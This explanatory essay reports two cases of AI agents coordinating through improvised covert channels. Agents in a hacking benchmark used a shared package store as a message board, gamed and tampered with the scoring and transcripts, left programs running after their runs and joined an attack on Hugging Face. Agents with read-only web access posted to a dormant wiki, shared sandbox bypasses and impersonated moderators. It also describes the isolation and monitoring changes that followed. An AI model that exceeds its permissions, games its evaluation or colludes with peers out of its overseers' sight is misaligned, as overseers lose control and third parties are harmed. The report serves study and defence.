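In two cases from 2026, investigators could read thousands of messages that AI agents had written to each other through channels that nobody had provided for that purpose. The economists who studied petrol stations, by contrast, could see prices but not the programs behind them. Both 2026 cases arose by accident while agents worked on assigned tasks. Nobody ran the same tasks with the channel closed, so the cases show how agents used the channels but are weaker evidence of what would have happened without them.

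### A package store that became a message board

OpenAI uses a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can break into software. In each task, an agent has to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed computer environment without direct access to the internet. The sandboxes could reach an internal store of software packages, run on a product called Artifactory, so that agents could install the software they needed.

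The store was the weak point in this isolation. Many sandboxes shared it, and it did not hide one user's activity from other users. An agent with permission to install packages could also leave text there for other agents to find.

Agents began making their own message boards in May, during training runs on other tasks. One agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. They posted them using login details OpenAI had issued for installing packages, without exploiting a security flaw. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run also gained administrator control of the package store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to that run and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

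On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down. OpenAI's rebuild erased the old messages, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route to administrator control. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again exchanging messages through the store, this time by writing them into folder names. The store was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and the rebuild had not closed every way of using it.

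### What the agents wrote to each other

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the days that followed. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. Most of the agents they studied ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

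The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent that cannot finish keeps working and so has longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

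METR sorted the messages and files from 7 to 13 July by content:

| Content | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assigning work | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the logs of their actions, to see how they had obtained the flag. Much of their later activity was deception aimed at this check, which OpenAI had not set up. The agents had spread the mistaken belief through the message board, along with their discoveries.

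The agents came to rely on the board partly because it remained after their runs ended. An agent near the end of its run could leave its notes to a successor, as the board's founder did for a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor then assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with it. Agents also developed rules for shared work, including holds and vetoes, and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began publishing keys for signing their messages cryptographically.

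Some discoveries required an agent to risk failing its own task. An agent normally learns nothing about how the scorer works, because its run ends when it submits. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board after their runs ended. Others tried to crash the program they were supposed to break into, to test whether a modified version would replace it. The benefits of these experiments went to other agents, yet METR saw little explicit trading of favours and no free-riding.

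Unlike sellers in a cartel, these agents did not compete. One agent's passing score took nothing from another, so there was no equivalent of a price cut to deter. Many volunteers also believed they had already lost their own score, because their transcripts showed that they had seen the flag too early. They therefore had little to lose by sacrificing it, and coordinators used this argument to pressure agents that hesitated.

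The messages also changed what their readers did. In one exchange, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private data set to request access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the plan, citing the objection in its reasoning. This is evidence of positive listening, although nobody reran the situation without the reply to see whether the agent would have dropped the plan anyway.

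### Why about 700 agents joined an attack

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract internal data from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in total. By 13 July, they had gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code and data.

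OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason, 89 gave finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

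METR's account fits the order of events better. The agents could already produce the correct flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But most of the 100 agents gave both reasons, and earlier records could also show how the scorer had judged other agents, so the percentages for the main motive are less reliable than the overall pattern.

These percentages also come from a language model's reading of the transcripts, which METR did not have time to inspect carefully. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

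The selection of transcripts also limits the findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators received the transcripts of those that had used the board. The high rate of participation in the attack therefore applies to agents that had already joined an unsanctioned group, and is weak evidence of how the model behaves on its own.

### About 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki

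On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported a second case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The site keeps a history of its edits, so the researchers could recover most of what the agents wrote, including pages the administrator had deleted.

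The posts show agents answering series of timed questions, usually five, by looking up information on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of more than 43 minutes. The time limits for the later questions were very short, so answers already posted by other agents were valuable. Agents asked for answers, pooled their results and tried to predict later questions. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

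Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but the number of agents is uncertain because one agent can use several names. The article describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts are about web lookups. Von Arx and colleagues do not know whether the agents were being trained or tested.

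They infer that the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and found a way to write through their read access. They also infer, with good support, that the agents came from OpenAI. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Neither fact is conclusive alone, because an agent can give a false origin and Azure has many other customers.

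The timing suggests that OpenAI knew about the posts. Network addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but stopped on 22 June and returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the site. The researchers conclude that OpenAI probably intervened. The agents' task could also have happened to end when the edits stopped, but this would not explain the visits.

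Von Arx and colleagues believe that this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because the tasks differed and the wiki had gone quiet before the main July board opened. The two groups could still have a common origin. The first known attempt to edit a public wiki came on 11 May, one day before the first request for help in OpenAI's package store. If the same training had taught both groups to look for shared places to write, they would not be independent pieces of evidence.

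OpenAI's technical report, published nine days before the wiki report, included a hypothetical example that resembles the wiki case, with agents exchanging answers to test questions through web addresses stored on a shared page. It did not explicitly mention the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that New York State legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The wiki's host said OpenAI had not contacted him.

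Later searches found agents on more websites but did not settle who built them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described the agents on those sites as "seemingly" built by OpenAI. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still described the wiki agents as "believed to be OpenAI's".

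### What the two cases have in common

| | Package store | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a program through one given weakness | Answer timed questions from the web |
| Intended limit | No contact with other agents or the internet | Reading the internet but not writing to it |
| Shared place | Internal store of software packages | Public website with little traffic |
| Main period | 8–13 July | 24 May–22 June |
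| Evidence | Messages and the agents' reasoning | Posts, edit history and network addresses |

In both cases, agents could improve their results by sharing what they knew. The incentive was more direct on the wiki, where one agent could immediately use another's answer. On the July board, most agents had different tasks but the same scorer, so they looked for a method that would work for all of them.

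Both groups also needed a place where one agent could write and others would look. They found one because many agents with the same tools and similar problems searched in the same places. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, possibly because the agents came from the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. Nobody outside the developer has established which model wrote the wiki posts.

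OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. The attack may well have needed all three, but the message boards were less unusual. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had improvised several kinds of message board since at least May, and METR points to reports of such boards among other companies' agents.

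### Teamwork or knowing evasion

In late July, before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may have thought they were only completing a task, not cheating. Several facts support this reading. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised a channel when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI's review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, while more serious forms, such as improper data sharing, rose sharply. An agent trained this way could mistake a request on the board for a normal assignment from a colleague. Some agents also used the board to look for legitimate solutions.

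The agents' reasoning supports a harsher view of the attack on Hugging Face. Their instructions restricted them to one weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, and many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." Another recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none in which an agent did. Agents sometimes raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents had the authority to decide.

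At least 20% of the agents METR studied also showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The tampering was almost always aimed at the automated scorer or a security check. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to hide from people, but it warns that its scans could have missed stronger cases.

Teamwork and knowing evasion seem to describe different stages of the agents' behaviour. Leaving a note in a shared store when a file is missing looks like teamwork in a poorly isolated environment. Breaking into another company's servers after acknowledging that the task does not allow it is knowing evasion, if "knowing" is judged by behaviour. It is uncertain how often agents knew they were breaking the rules, because METR based this part of its analysis on only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time.

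The evidence from the wiki includes the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Agents shared ways around network restrictions and impersonated the site's moderators. One noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a name starting with ZZZ. The agents were trying to keep the channel open, but it is unclear whether they understood that their developer had meant to prevent them from writing.

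Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, considers such communication a risk in itself because it can help agents develop goals of their own (*Import AI 472*, 2026). Clark also describes a DeepMind study in which agents working on mathematics began to cheat even though their message board had been approved. An official channel therefore does not guarantee good behaviour.

### Changes to isolation and monitoring

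OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. It later removed the store from this research environment and shut down the internal model. High-risk agents must now run in more strongly separated virtual machines, with a second layer of network controls outside the machines. They are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through any service except a cached access service for specific tasks.

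OpenAI also extended automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning to training and testing, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This addresses the failure of 27 June, when staff saw the message board but let the run continue. OpenAI plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents a trigger for escalation and to train models to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels.

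According to OpenAI, the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents stated their plans openly in their reasoning while they worked on disguising their actions. The monitor therefore depends on agents continuing to reason openly.

Agents that share the cached access service may be able to leave traces in it for each other, as they did in the package store. If the service can fetch new pages from the internet, a website may record the request, which is apparently how agents with read access wrote to the wiki. To isolate agents, a designer therefore has to check what each permitted request changes and who else can see the change, even for requests that appear to be read-only.
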